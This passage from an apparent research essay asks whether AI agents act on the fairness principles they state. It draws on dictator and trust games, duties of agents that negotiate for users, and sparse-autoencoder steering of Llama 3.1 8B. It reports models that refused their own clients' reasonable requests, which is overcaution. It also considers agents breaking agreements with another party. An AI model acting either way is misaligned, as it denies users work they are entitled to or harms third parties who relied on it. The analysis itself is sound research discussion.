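The size of the effect in a two-stage test is uncertain, because favouring a name differs from taking money from a receiver, and in Dong and colleagues' survey a known starting income made only a modest difference to which society models chose. But Neuman himself expects that a model with lasting goals or a job in an organisation could become an interested party. If a giver pays out under K because it is playing a role, the receiver still loses 20 points. Neuman's objection is a reason not to call the giver a hypocrite, but the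 giver's impartial answer behind the veil would still have failed to predict what it did.

### Acting for a user

An agent can also gain an interest in the outcome by representing someone. Suppose Maya's agent meets two other people's agents before anyone knows who will control the money. They agree that E is final, and Maya then draws the role of giver. Maya's agent now seems to owe her the 90 and to owe the others an equal division.

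*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on people's behalf, draws on five duties from agency law:

- **Loyalty:** never commit the person to terms worse than their limit.
- **Obedience:** take binding steps only with the person's authority.
- **Confidentiality:** keep their sensitive facts and weaknesses private.
- **Candour:** make no false factual claims for them.
- **Diligence:** pursue the available remedies when the other side stonewalls.

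These duties remove much of the apparent conflict. If Maya authorised the agent to agree to E, the agreement is hers, and the agent serves her by carrying it out. If she didn't, the agent should have asked her before agreeing. The agent can still argue for K during the first negotiation, or openly propose K afterwards and offer the receiver compensation.

The case is harder if Maya orders the agent to take the 90 anyway. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent should be loyal to the person it represents unless this would break the law. It adds that an agent that puts its own values first, at that person's expense, is less loyal than we require a human agent to be. If the agreement isn't legally binding, this view seems to favour obeying Maya.

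Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests more resistance. It asks Claude to help society and the people it works with or on behalf of, while avoiding unethical or deceptive actions. An agent that follows it might refuse Maya, especially if she had planned from the start to break the agreement and used the agent's vote for E to mislead the others. Anthropic lists itself, the businesses that build on its models and their users as the "principals" whose requests Claude has to balance. The receiver is not a principal, so Claude's honesty and concern for other people would have to protect the receiver.

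If an agent takes the 90 because Maya ordered it to, this shows that it ranks her instruction above the agreement, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks a principle of fairness. If it takes the 90 without an order, merely because Maya would gain, it has treated representing her as permission to break the agreement. Researchers would therefore need to vary whether the user authorised the agreement and whether she later told the agent to break it.

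Existing tests of loyalty don't measure whether a model keeps its agreements with the other party. Li and Shi, one of whom works for a company that sells agents for negotiating bills, tested 13 models on conversations with both a client and another party. Nine models failed in about 20% of cases or fewer. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused their own client's reasonable requests. Conceding the client's position under pressure counts as a failure, but none of the six failure categories covers breaking an agreement with the other party, so an agent that does this could still score well.

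### Looking inside the model

When behaviour fits several explanations, researchers can try to examine what produces it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for the dictator game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, using a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the model gave away 46.4% of the money under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker, and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish".

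They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They picked 2,048 features, about 0.02% of the total, that consistently distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one. They then kept the generous prompt but gave some of these features the values they had under the selfish prompt.

Changing 328 features that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Changing a similar number of features linked to quick judgements reduced it by 1.0 point, and changing a random set of the remaining features reduced it by 0.6. So the features linked to reasoning help cause the giving.

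Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences between the prompts into a single adjustment, which they could apply without calling the model generous or selfish. In a trust game, where an investor decides how much money to entrust to another player, the model normally invested 16.4%. This rose to 43.2% when they adjusted the model toward generosity and fell to 2.8% when they adjusted it toward selfishness. The same adjustment hardly changed its answers to three number puzzles.

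In the ultimatum game, adjusting the model in the generous direction raised its offers but also the minimum share it would accept. If the adjustment had only made the model more generous, it should have accepted smaller shares as the responder. The adjustment may therefore affect the model's standard of equal sharing more than its kindness towards the other player.

This method can't yet distinguish a principle that a model holds from one it recites. The features came from comparing the words "generous" and "selfish", and a model playing a generous character would also share more in several games. The researchers studied only one small model and calculated its gifts from its next-word probabilities, so models that reason at length before answering may work differently.

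A version designed for the two-stage test could get closer. Researchers could compare the model's internal activity when it chooses E behind the veil with its activity when it chooses K, and build an adjustment from the difference. They would then apply it in separate runs, once when asking which rule is fair and once when the giver divides the money. If the adjustment changed the stated rule but not the payout, the statement and the action would appear to have different causes, as we would expect if the model were only reciting the principle. If it changed both, they would share at least some causes.

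Even then, the model might be consistently playing a fair-minded character. This makes no difference to the receiver as long as the character stays the same, so researchers should also check whether the model keeps the rule when the prompt gives it a different persona. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, replacing "generous" with "selfish" cut the model's giving by more than half.
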